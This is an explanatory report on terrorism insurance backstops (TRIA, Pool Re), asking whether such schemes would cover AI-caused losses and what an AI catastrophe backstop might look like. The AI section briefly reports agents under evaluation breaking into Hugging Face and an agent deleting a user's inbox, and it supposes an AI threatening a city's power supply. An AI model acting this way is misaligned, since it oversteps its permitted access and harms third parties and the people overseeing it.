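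Supporters reply that without the backstop there would be little private cover to displace. They argue that insurers sell terrorism cover, and reinsurers protect them, only because the government limits their potential losses.

Both claims can be true of different parts of a loss. When the regional insurer in the earlier example lost $700 million, the Treasury paid $400 million and the insurer bore the other $300 million. A private reinsurer would have to compete with free federal cover for the $400 million, but not for the $300 million. Crowding out should therefore appear as a lack of private cover for the losses the Treasury would pay. An active private market for the losses insurers keep is only weak evidence against it.

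### Markets without a backstop

The United States had no government backstop for the 14 months between September 11 and TRIA. An early draft of *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010) reports that O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover before the attacks. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The annual price of $1 million of cover rose from $167 to $46,000, which would make sense if insurers expected to lose the whole $150 million about once every 22 years.

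That helps the supporters' case, but the year after a catastrophe is a poor guide to later years. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) points out that some terrorism cover was returning before TRIA passed. Commercial insurance prices were also rising much more slowly by the third quarter of 2002. The paper compares this with Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, after which reinsurance prices rose, new capital came in and prices eventually fell, all without federal reinsurance. An article published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, also compares the 2001 crisis with the reinsurers' retreat after Andrew.

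The comparison is weaker for the largest losses. Brown and colleagues estimate that a major California earthquake would cost $100 billion or more, but a nuclear explosion in New York might cost trillions. They accept that private insurers would struggle with the largest and rarest attacks, and are most confident in private cover for the lower layers of loss.

The only later test was a 12-day lapse. The program expired at the end of 2014, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked the renewal bill, and President Obama signed a new one on 12 January 2015. BRINK's *Terror Proofing the Economy*, an interview with Michel-Kerjan from just before the lapse, said that insurers would gain the right to cancel terrorism policies after 1 January. Some insurers have gone further when a renewal ran late. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, a group of businesses that buy cover, told the Federal Insurance Office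 that its members had received policies with "springing exclusions", which would void their terrorism cover if TRIA expired during the policy's term.

Those clauses are better evidence than the lapse itself because they show that some insurers had decided in advance not to carry the risk without the government. The Federal Insurance Office says that markets have fluctuated during lapses and near-lapses, but it gives no figures. Twelve days was too short for a new reinsurer to raise money and start selling, and almost everyone expected Congress to renew the law. The lapse could show how insurers first react to losing the backstop, but testing for crowding out would take several years.

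### What share prices showed in 2002

Brown and colleagues used share prices to study this question. If investors expected TRIA to help the businesses it was meant to help, those businesses' shares should have risen when the bill became more likely to pass.

The study picked 13 events between October 2001 and November 2002, from the insurers' first proposal to the signing of the law. It used 250 or 400 earlier trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and counted any remaining movement around an event as abnormal. If a share that usually tracks the market falls 2 percent while the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is minus 3 percent. Because the same news affects a whole industry at once, the study estimated returns for each industry's companies together instead of treating them as independent.

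Share prices mostly fell on good news for the bill. Over the 11 trading days around the Senate vote of 20 November 2002, property and casualty insurers lost 2.95 percent, life insurers 4.68 percent, and insurance agents and brokers 5.03 percent. Shares in banks, transport companies and real estate investment trusts (listed companies that own buildings) also fell. Construction companies showed no significant reaction. Utilities gained 2.39 percent in the days up to the vote, then fell when the president signed the bill.

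Brown and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Lost freedom to refuse.** Insurers had been able to exclude terrorism since early 2002, and TRIA made them offer it again.
- **Crowding out.** Investors may have expected better private arrangements to emerge if the government stayed away.
- **Smaller rescues.** Investors may have expected generous federal aid after an attack, and a program with fixed terms could have lowered that hope. Economists call the underlying problem the Samaritan's dilemma: someone who expects to be rescued has less reason to prepare.

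The fall in brokers' share prices is the result that best fits crowding out. Brokers earn commission on premiums and pay no claims, so the duty to offer cover could not hurt them. The fall suggests that investors expected lower premium income with the government involved. But lower premiums would be good for customers, and customers' share prices fell too. Shares in real estate trusts, which were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries, even rose when talks on the bill collapsed in December 2001.

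The study is decent evidence that investors did not welcome TRIA, but much weaker evidence about why. Life insurers got nothing from the law and had no duties under it, yet their shares fell further than those of property and casualty insurers, which suggests that share prices were partly reacting to something else. The 11-day periods around the Senate vote and the signing share seven trading days, so they hardly give two separate results. The study also can't distinguish crowding out from an expectation of smaller government rescues, because both would lower building owners' share prices.

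### Private reinsurance in the United States

Federal terms have become less generous since 2003, and private reinsurance has grown, though it is hard to say by how much. The Treasury estimated that $4 billion to $6 billion of terrorism reinsurance was available in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. Insurers other than captives reported $74.6 billion of cover for a single terrorism loss in 2022 and $76.6 billion in 2023, and the Federal Insurance Office says the totals have changed little since.

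The older figures are estimates of how much cover the market could supply, while the newer ones are totals of what all insurers have bought, so the difference between them is not a tenfold increase in cover. If ten insurers in ten cities each bought $2 billion of cover, the newer measure would be $20 billion, though a bomb in one city might draw on only $2 billion of it.

In 2025, about 69 percent of this reinsurance held by insurers other than captives covered their 20 percent share of losses above the deductible, with the government covering the other 80 percent. Critics can say that insurers buy private cover only for the fifth that the government leaves them. Supporters can say that reinsurers like to cover losses that the government shares.

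Every category of insurer except captives buys more reinsurance for natural catastrophes than for terrorism, and the terrorism total is growing more slowly. Reinsurers are not short of capital, which grew by nearly 85 percent between 2014 and 2025, to about $805 billion. Either insurers want little terrorism reinsurance because the Treasury gives them so much for free, or reinsurers limit what they sell because a single attack could hit many of their customers at once.

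Prices and availability help show whether weak demand or reluctant reinsurers limit private cover. Insurers don't complain of scarce reinsurance for ordinary bombings and shootings, and the broker Marsh told the Treasury that the 2025 market had "abundant capacity and competitive pricing". Weak demand therefore looks like the main limit, as the crowding-out argument predicts. For nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, the insurers' trade association described reinsurance as extremely limited. Free federal cover can't fully explain this scarcity, because insurers still have to bear their deductibles on such losses, and few reinsurers will cover even those.

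The scarcity of terrorism catastrophe bonds also suggests that public cover crowds out private cover. The Federal Insurance Office knows of only two terrorism bond programs, Pool Re's and one that the French pool GAREAT began with €100 million in 2024. Both sponsors are schemes that need to protect their own funds. The United States has the world's largest market for catastrophe risk, but apparently nobody there has found it worthwhile to sell a bond to cover losses that the Treasury reinsures for free.

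The Federal Insurance Office has seen no market disruption from the stepwise changes under the 2015 law, which shifted more of the risk to private insurers. Insurers could evidently carry more than the earlier terms required, though nobody knows how much of the difference TRIA had crowded out and how much insurers could take on only as their capital grew.

### What Pool Re handed back

Crowding out is easier to judge in Britain, because Pool Re has deliberately moved risk to private firms. It bought no retrocession for its first 22 years. In 2015 it bought £1.8 billion of cover, and by March 2026 the total was £2.75 billion, with a record number of reinsurers taking part.

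Its members have also taken on more risk. Their combined retentions almost doubled in about a year, from £275 million to £536 million, after new contracts gave them more choice over how much to keep.

Pool Re presents this as a success in protecting the taxpayer, and it is one. It also shows that at least part of the earlier public cover took business that private firms would have accepted. Reinsurers were willing to insure London offices against bombs before the 22 years had passed, and they sold cover once the scheme asked for it. Insurers kept more risk once the contract let them.

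A reinsurer with a share of the £2.75 billion knows the most it can lose, and the unlimited Treasury guarantee remains above it. Retentions of £536 million spread over more than 100 members average around £5 million each. These figures show that private firms will take a defined layer in the middle of a large loss, but not that anyone would insure the top of a £20 billion loss, or a dirty bomb in the City of London, if the Treasury withdrew its guarantee.

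The British experience also suggests that crowding out is reversible. Pool Re did not have to close to bring private money in.

### Would the government pay anyway?

Another argument for the backstop is that the alternative to TRIA may not be a free market, because Congress tends to help after disasters. It gave airlines $5 billion in cash within weeks of September 11, along with loan guarantees. If it would do the same for uninsured businesses after the next attack, ending TRIA would replace a program that recovers its money with aid that the government doesn't recover.

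In 2014, Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how much the federal government would spend after an attack with and without TRIA. They reasoned that without TRIA, fewer businesses would have terrorism cover, so uninsured losses would be larger and Congress would spend more on disaster aid. With TRIA, the Treasury would pay insurers but recoup much or all of the money. They found that TRIA would reduce federal spending by as much as $7 billion for attacks causing losses of up to about $50 billion.

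That range includes every terrorist attack so far. It may be wider now, because the industry retention amount has more than doubled since 2014.

The estimate depends on its assumption about aid. After hurricanes, most federal help goes to households and public infrastructure, and a business can usually hope for a loan of no more than $2 million. The owner of a $500 million tower could not count on Congress to rebuild it. The airline rescue shows that Congress sometimes does much more for an industry it thinks essential, but one rescue does not establish a general practice. Much of the saving is also a transfer from commercial policyholders to taxpayers, since policyholders pay the surcharges that reduce the public cost.

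TRIA doesn't remove the pressure for aid, either. More than half of insured commercial property, measured by policy limits, lacks terrorism cover, so many owners would still ask Congress for help after a large bombing.

Still, the argument weakens the simplest version of the critics' case. If businesses expect a rescue, private reinsurers would be competing with free aid even after free reinsurance ended. To help them flourish, the government would have to repeal TRIA and also convince everyone that it would refuse to help. The share price study lends this some support, because hopes of a rescue are one of its explanations for why investors disliked a program with fixed terms.

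### Incentives to spread risk and protect buildings

Free reinsurance can also change how insurers behave. For example, an insurer with a $200 million deductible could insure two $500 million towers, either in different cities or side by side. If each city has the same small chance, p, of an attack that would destroy every tower the insurer covers there, the table shows what the insurer itself would pay, in millions of dollars.

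| | Towers in two cities | Towers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss per attack | 500 | 1,000 |
| Insurer pays per attack, with TRIA | 260 | 360 |
| Insurer's average yearly cost, with TRIA | 520 × p | 360 × p |
| Insurer's average yearly cost, without TRIA | 1,000 × p | 1,000 × p |

Without TRIA, the average cost is the same whether the towers are side by side or in two cities, and a prudent insurer would choose two cities to avoid losing $1 billion at once. With TRIA, insuring towers side by side is cheaper on average, because the insurer uses up one deductible instead of two. The insurer still risks a larger single loss, but the gap is much smaller, at $360 million against $260 million rather than $1 billion against $500 million.

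Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, tested whether insurers behave like this. They used policy data on hundreds of companies to compare property cover, which has no federal backstop, with terrorism cover, which does. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism cover, and their liquidity (ready money) had less effect on how much of it they were willing to supply. They called this "tentative evidence for moral hazard", meaning that insurers took less care because someone else would bear part of the loss.

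The evidence that TRIA crowds out private cover is tentative. Terrorism risk is concentrated in a few city centers, and Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found prices in the New York area twice as high as elsewhere, so terrorism cover might be less spread out than property cover even without TRIA. GAO also found that most insurers limit how much they sell in particular areas, which suggests that the deductible still makes them careful.

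The same logic applies to owners. Suppose the property company with the $500 million tower could halve the yearly chance of losing it, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, with barriers that cost $150,000 a year. The barriers would reduce the average loss by $250,000 a year, so they are worth building. But the company's captive would bear only about $101 million of the loss, with the Treasury paying the rest. The barriers would save the company only about $50,000 a year on average, less than they cost, so it would leave them out.

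Brown and colleagues make this point about free government reinsurance, and add that surcharges collected after an attack don't encourage protection the way premiums charged beforehand would.

In practice the effect may be small. Captives are an extreme case, and owners also protect their buildings to keep the people inside alive. Ordinary premiums are often so low that a discount for good security wouldn't pay for much of it. Even at the 2025 average price for certified standalone cover, insuring the tower would cost $277,000 a year, so a 10 percent discount would be worth less than $28,000. More protection also doesn't always benefit the public, since attackers can switch targets. The incentive argument is sound in theory, and some evidence supports the part about insurers, but CBO found little evidence in 2015 of how TRIA had changed owners' behavior.

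### Who makes each case

Many of the program's defenders benefit from it. The Federal Insurance Office received 18 comments for its 2026 review, and 13 came from insurers, reinsurers, brokers or businesses that buy cover, or from groups that represent them. A House subcommittee heard four witnesses in September 2025, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Housing and Insurance Subcommittee Examines the Functions of the Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2025), a reprint of the committee's release. One led an insurance group and spoke for mutual insurers, and another ran the American business of Marsh, which earns money from placing the cover. The other two were Webel, of the Congressional Research Service, and Jason Schupp of the Centers for Better Insurance, who called TRIA "the country's bargain with the insurance industry". Nobody quoted in the release argues that the program displaces private cover.

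Some of the arguments are old. In 2004, six insurance and financial trade groups commissioned a study from the economist Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Deal, according to Claims Journal. In the study, published by the consultancy Analysis Group, Hubbard and Deal credited TRIA with improving the market by limiting insurers' exposure to catastrophic losses, and with "a stabilizing influence on the economy". The Reinsurance Association of America, one of the six sponsors, used almost the same sentence in its 2026 comments to the Treasury.

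Reinsurers have a stake in whether TRIA crowds out private cover, but that doesn't make their view wrong. They say their present capacity depends on TRIA, though they should want it gone if it were simply taking their business. Their capacity may depend on it partly because TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, which creates customers for reinsurance of insurers' deductibles and their 20 percent share of losses above them.

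The supporters' best argument concerns workers' compensation, where state law leaves insurers no way to exclude a nuclear or chemical attack. Without a backstop, insurers in other lines could exclude terrorism and keep selling the rest of their cover, but a workers' compensation insurer would have to stop insuring employers in crowded places or risk a loss that might bankrupt it. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, warned the Treasury that ending the program could at best bring dramatic price increases in some of these markets and at worst destabilize them (NAIC 2026). State regulators don't receive free reinsurance as insurers do, though they would have to deal with any insurers that failed.

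The critics' best argument is about the layers below that. Smetters (2005), in *Insuring Against Terrorism*, wrote of the "supposed" failure of the private market, and since then private firms have taken a larger share every time a government has offered them one. American insurers also sell some standalone terrorism policies with no federal backing. Demand would probably hold up if prices rose, since Michel-Kerjan and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent price increase cut large companies' purchases of terrorism cover by only 2.4 percent. Critics can therefore ask Congress to keep raising the deductible until insurers or reinsurers start to pull back, without having to show that private insurers could cover a nuclear attack. Deductibles have risen for more than twenty years, and neither group has pulled back yet.

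## Checking whether existing schemes would cover AI-caused losses

Congress and the British Parliament wrote their terrorism laws before AI systems could plan an attack or break into a computer network, and neither law mentions AI. Whether a scheme would pay therefore depends on who acted and why, and on what the damaged business's own policy covers. The table covers four cases, assuming losses exceed each scheme's thresholds.

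| Case | Would the US program pay? | Would Pool Re pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to plan an attack | Yes, if the policies cover that kind of damage | Yes, if the attackers have some link to an organisation |
| AI agents cause damage that no person intended | No, because nobody was trying to coerce | No, because nobody acted for a violent organisation |
| One faulty model causes losses at thousands of firms | No, because an accident is not terrorism | No, because an accident is not terrorism |
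| A state carries out an AI-assisted cyberattack | Only if it meant to coerce the American public or government, and the policies cover state attacks | Only for physical damage and the income lost with it, and not in a war |

### Terrorists who plan with AI

The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, as amended (U.S. Treasury, 2002), defines terrorism by the attackers and their aim, regardless of the tools they use. If a group used a chatbot to choose a target and design a bomb, "an individual or individuals" would still have carried out the attack, and the Treasury Secretary could certify it like any other bombing.

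AI could still affect who gets paid if it helped the group make a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (NBCR) weapon. Many American property policies exclude NBCR losses, whereas Pool Re covers them and describes its cover as effectively all-risks (Pool Re, 2024).

In Britain, the problem is attackers who work alone. Under the UK's *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993*, an organisation can be "any association or combination of persons", so two friends with a shared plan might be enough. But a chatbot is not a person, so someone who used AI in place of accomplices would still be acting alone. AI may make it easier for lone attackers to do what once took a group.

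Lord Lloyd of Berwick, a retired judge, asked in the House of Lords in January 2003 for an assurance that Pool Re covered attackers with no known organisation behind them (Hansard (2003)). In practice the Treasury has interpreted the scheme's wording broadly. It certified the 2017 Westminster attack as terrorism, although the police found no evidence that Islamic State had directed the attacker.

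### Agents that nobody told to attack

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not meet TRIA's definition of terrorism, however much it cost.

The obstacle to covering AI-caused losses under TRIA is its requirement that an individual commit the act in order to coerce. Congress used the wider term "person", which includes businesses, nonprofits and state governments, for those who suffer losses and file claims, but chose "individual" for those who commit terrorism. A company therefore can't be a terrorist under TRIA, and an AI system fits the definition even less.

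Lawyers might argue that OpenAI's employees committed the act, since they set the agents running. The employees are individuals, but they were running a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to coerce anybody. If an AI system threatened, without any human instruction, to cut off a city's electricity unless the government met its demands, the attempt to coerce would be obvious, but no individual would be making it. As the law stands, an AI agent's attack counts as terrorism only if a person with a coercive purpose is using the agent as a tool.

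If a Secretary certified such an event despite the definition, no court could overrule the decision, but insurers could hardly set their prices on the hope that this would happen.

Pool Re wouldn't pay either, because its cover requires a link to an organisation that uses force or violence to influence governments, and OpenAI doesn't do that. Its cover for cyberattacks also requires physical damage.

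Private insurers or the companies themselves therefore bear the cost of a break-in like this one. A victim like Hugging Face has a fairly ordinary cyber claim, since an outsider broke into its systems. The company that ran the agents has a weaker claim because, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard policies typically exclude or fail to address harm that a client's own AI does to others. Nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI's insurance paid anything.

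Policy definitions cause trouble even when an agent damages only its owner. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of a company that lets an autonomous system into its network to find and repair security flaws. The system exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has a loss, but the system had permission to be in the network, so the policy's definition of "unauthorized access" may not fit.

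### One faulty model, thousands of losses

Suppose thousands of businesses use the same AI model to approve payments and order stock, and a bad update causes errors in both for a day. This would be an accident, so neither scheme would pay, however large the total losses.

The closest real event is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at up to $1.5 billion, more than seven times TRIA's program trigger. The Federal Insurance Office treats the outage as a near miss that showed how one incident could cause catastrophic losses.

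Sabotage would meet the definition if the saboteur corrupted the model to force a change in government policy. But TRIA covers only certain lines of insurance, and AI errors often lead to claims in the others. Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), the Treasury's rules for the program, excludes professional liability insurance (which covers mistakes in occupations such as architecture, accounting or law), medical malpractice insurance and commercial motor insurance. An engineer's faulty drawing, a wrong diagnosis and a crash by a driverless lorry could all result from the same corrupted model, and TRIA would probably cover none of the resulting liability claims. General liability and product liability insurance are eligible, so coverage would depend largely on whom the victims sued and for what.

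For example, the sabotage might cost insurers $250 million on professional liability policies and $150 million on cyber policies. Only the cyber losses would count towards the $200 million trigger, so the Treasury would pay nothing, even though insurers had lost $400 million in total. Insurers also have no duty to offer terrorism cover in the excluded lines, so some professional liability customers might have none.

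Technology companies are especially exposed to this gap. The American Academy of Actuaries' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a letter to the Treasury about the program, says that many of them buy a single policy combining professional liability and cyber cover, and that these companies "may present the largest aggregate exposure for a cyber catastrophe". The Federal Insurance Office found that 11 percent of the US cyber premiums reported to it for 2025 were for insurance outside the eligible lines, and it thinks the true share is probably higher.

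### A cyberattack by a state

TRIA doesn't exclude attacks by foreign governments. It requires that individuals commit the act, and intelligence officers are individuals. Its war exclusion applies only to wars declared by Congress. The statute doesn't require a public finding that the attackers were "nongovernmental terrorists", although the American Academy of Actuaries lists one among the program's requirements.

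The purpose test would still exclude most state cyberattacks. Spies usually want information, some governments steal money, and some attacks are aimed at a different country. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program, in Ukraine, and it spread to companies across Europe, Asia and the Americas. It did enormous damage in the United States, but Russia was attacking Ukraine, not trying to coerce Americans. The actuaries argue that such damage is within the intent of TRIA. They may be right about what Congress would have wanted, but the definition requires an effort to coerce the American public or government.

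The White House took about eight months to blame Russia publicly. Because the source and motive of a cyberattack can stay unclear for so long, the actuaries want a separate standard for cyberattacks that doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers. But officials can seldom know what unidentified attackers wanted, so such a standard would in effect drop the purpose test and make the program a general backstop for cyberattacks.

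Using AI in an attack would not change any of these clauses, though it could make the attack faster and more widespread. Exclusions in private policies are the more immediate obstacle to coverage. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion for its NotPetya losses because they considered the attack an act of war, but New Jersey courts rejected that argument. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If such an exclusion applies, the Treasury has no insured loss to share.

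Pool Re has covered terrorism by cyber means since April 2018, but only for physical damage and the income lost as a direct result. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the cover excludes intangible assets. If a hostile state's agents hacked a factory's furnace and burned the building down, Pool Re might pay, provided the Treasury accepted that the state's agency was an "organisation" and that the attack was not part of a war. Pool Re would not pay if the agents only erased the factory's records.

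### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Both schemes leave most AI losses to private insurers, and some insurers have started to exclude them. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional and directors' liability. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's use, development or deployment of AI.

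Verisk, whose standard policy wording much of the American insurance industry uses, released optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only the defamation-type harms. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them. It's unclear how many policies now include such exclusions.

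Other companies sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. It can pay if an AI tool's performance drops, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers cover of up to $50 million.

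Sums like that are adequate for a mishap at one company. But if 1,000 customers of the same model each claimed $10 million, the claims would total $10 billion and arrive all at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one provider that caused thousands of losses.

Pricing is also difficult, because insurers have few past claims and often can't establish what an agent did. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Records of its actions were sparse, and the agent might behave differently next time.

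### How an AI exclusion would weaken TRIA

In the United States, terrorism cover need only match the rest of the policy. An insurer that excludes AI losses whatever their cause could therefore presumably exclude them from its terrorism cover too, as it can with nuclear contamination.

Suppose terrorists take over an AI agent that controls the valves at a chemical plant, and the leak injures neighbours. The plant has accepted terrorism cover, but its general liability policy excludes injuries that arise out of AI. Even if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, the liability insurer owes nothing, so the Treasury has nothing to reimburse and the neighbours' claims fall on the plant's owner. Injured employees would still receive workers' compensation.

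An AI exclusion has to apply to terrorism and other losses alike. An insurer could not cover AI accidents but exclude AI-assisted terrorism, because its terrorism cover would then be materially worse than the rest of the policy. It could offer such a policy only if the customer had first turned down the full version and state law allowed it.

A very broad AI exclusion might affect claims from an ordinary bombing if the attackers had planned it with a chatbot. Directors' and officers' insurance is an eligible line under TRIA, and Berkley's exclusion applies to anyone's use of AI. If shareholders sued a company's directors for ignoring security warnings before the bombing, the insurer might argue that the claim arose from the attackers' use of AI. That argument would be strained, and only a court could settle it.

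State regulators have more influence over AI exclusions than the Treasury does. They can refuse to approve an exclusion in the policies they oversee, but they have much less control over foreign specialist insurers. If AI exclusions became standard, TRIA would cover less even if Congress didn't change the law.

### How cyber insurance came into the program

Cyber insurance raised a similar problem a decade ago. Some insurers reported their stand-alone cyber policies to regulators as professional liability insurance, which kept them out of TRIA. In January 2016, state regulators gave cyber liability its own category within a line of insurance that was already eligible. *Guidance Concerning Stand-Alone Cyber Liability Insurance Policies* (U.S. Treasury, 2016), published that December, confirmed that TRIA applied to policies in the new category. From April 2017, insurers had to offer terrorism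 cover with each new or renewed policy in that category. The Treasury later changed the program's regulations as a follow-up (U.S. Treasury, 2021).

None of this required a vote in Congress, and the new AI policies could enter the program the same way. The Treasury could treat them as eligible if regulators placed them in a category like the one for cyber, but they would remain excluded if insurers reported them as professional liability.

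Even if a policy is eligible for the program, a cyber event must still meet the law's definition of terrorism, according to the 2016 guidance. In 2026, the Federal Insurance Office concluded that the varied causes of cyber losses and the exclusions for catastrophic cyber losses complicate coverage under the program.

Judging by prices, insurers don't seem to expect much from this part of the program. Terrorism's share of the premium for stand-alone cyber policies fell from 7 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in 2025, or from $700 to $300 on a $10,000 premium. Insurers may think a certified cyberattack is unlikely, though competition for customers may also have lowered the share.

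### The case for a separate cyber backstop

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, thinks TRIA is the wrong tool for cyber losses. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), its comment to the Treasury, proposes a separate federal reinsurance program with these features:

- The government pays when insured cyber losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody has to certify anything.
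- Insurers and the government share losses much as they do under TRIA, with a retention, a cap and surcharges afterwards.
- Insurers that take part must share anonymised data on claims.
- The program reinsures only risks that insurers cover now, so acts of war stay out.

FDD mainly argues that cyber insurers can't spread their risk. A property insurer can cover buildings in different cities, but three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. A flaw in one of them can hit most of an insurer's customers at once, and reinsurers have the same problem. FDD adds that AI tools that find and exploit software flaws shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and the resulting losses.

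It also compares American cyber claims of about $3 billion in 2023 with a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That gap is weak evidence of a reinsurance shortage, because many firms choose not to buy cyber insurance.

The best argument against the proposal is that private cyber reinsurance is becoming easier to buy. The American Academy of Actuaries reports that supply is growing faster than demand. At the January 2026 renewals, risk-adjusted prices for one major type, which pays only above a set level of loss, fell by 32 percent. Insurers have also begun to issue catastrophe bonds for cyber losses, including one for cloud outages. The NAIC told the Treasury that there is no sign in cyber insurance of the broad shortage that followed September 11, and FDD concedes that the market is not in such a crisis. But cheap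 reinsurance for moderate losses doesn't prove that private firms would cover the very largest ones.

FDD's program would remove TRIA's biggest obstacle for AI losses, because it would not require proof that an individual meant to coerce. Losses from a faulty model that disabled thousands of firms, or from a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack, could qualify if cyber policies covered them. That condition is a major limit, because the program would not help a business whose cyber insurer had excluded AI. A wrong diagnosis or a driverless lorry's crash would still fall under other kinds of insurance.

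## Deciding whether AI catastrophes need a backstop of their own

Insurers are excluding AI from more and more policies, so a backstop like FDD's would have less to cover. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

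Companies can buy only small amounts of dedicated AI cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026, reports that Munich Re's policy for AI errors covers at most $50 million. The largest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

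A shortage of insurance doesn't by itself justify a state guarantee. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue, as TRIA's defenders do, that the government would help after a disaster anyway, and that by committing beforehand it could demand premiums and security measures in return. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they stand to gain from a larger market. Their argument is still serious, but its strength depends on the terms of the guarantee.

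### The nuclear model

Most of the proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed to get private companies to build nuclear power plants. The act limits what the industry owes the public after an accident and funds that amount in layers.

Each plant owner must buy $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify a funding source.

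Reactor owners pay their share of the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and some victims might have to wait that long.

In exchange for the limit, reactor owners bear all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. Ordinary property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so victims know whom to claim from and insurers have no reason to argue over whose policy applies.

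The second layer has never paid anything. The most expensive accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They paid evacuated families' living expenses in advance and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

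Like TRIA's record, this one offers little evidence about very large losses. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public and required government money. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry costs beyond that amount.

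European countries jointly fund part of the compensation for a nuclear accident, a layer that Price-Anderson lacks. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). A joint layer might suit an AI failure that crossed borders, though the €1.5 billion total would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

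### The proposals for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply the nuclear rules to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. A developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning it would pay even if it had not been careless. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

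A second 2024 paper, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a federal program to pay for AI disasters with losses too large for insurers. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. The government would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would estimate the probability. The program would have an expiry date so that Congress had to revisit it.

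The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many contributors. Under the usual version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no match, while one that gets $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million in total.

Trout later proposed a narrower requirement in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A handful of leading developers would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failing infrastructure. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Otherwise, the state would force ordinary insurers to set up a joint pool, which would cost the developers more.

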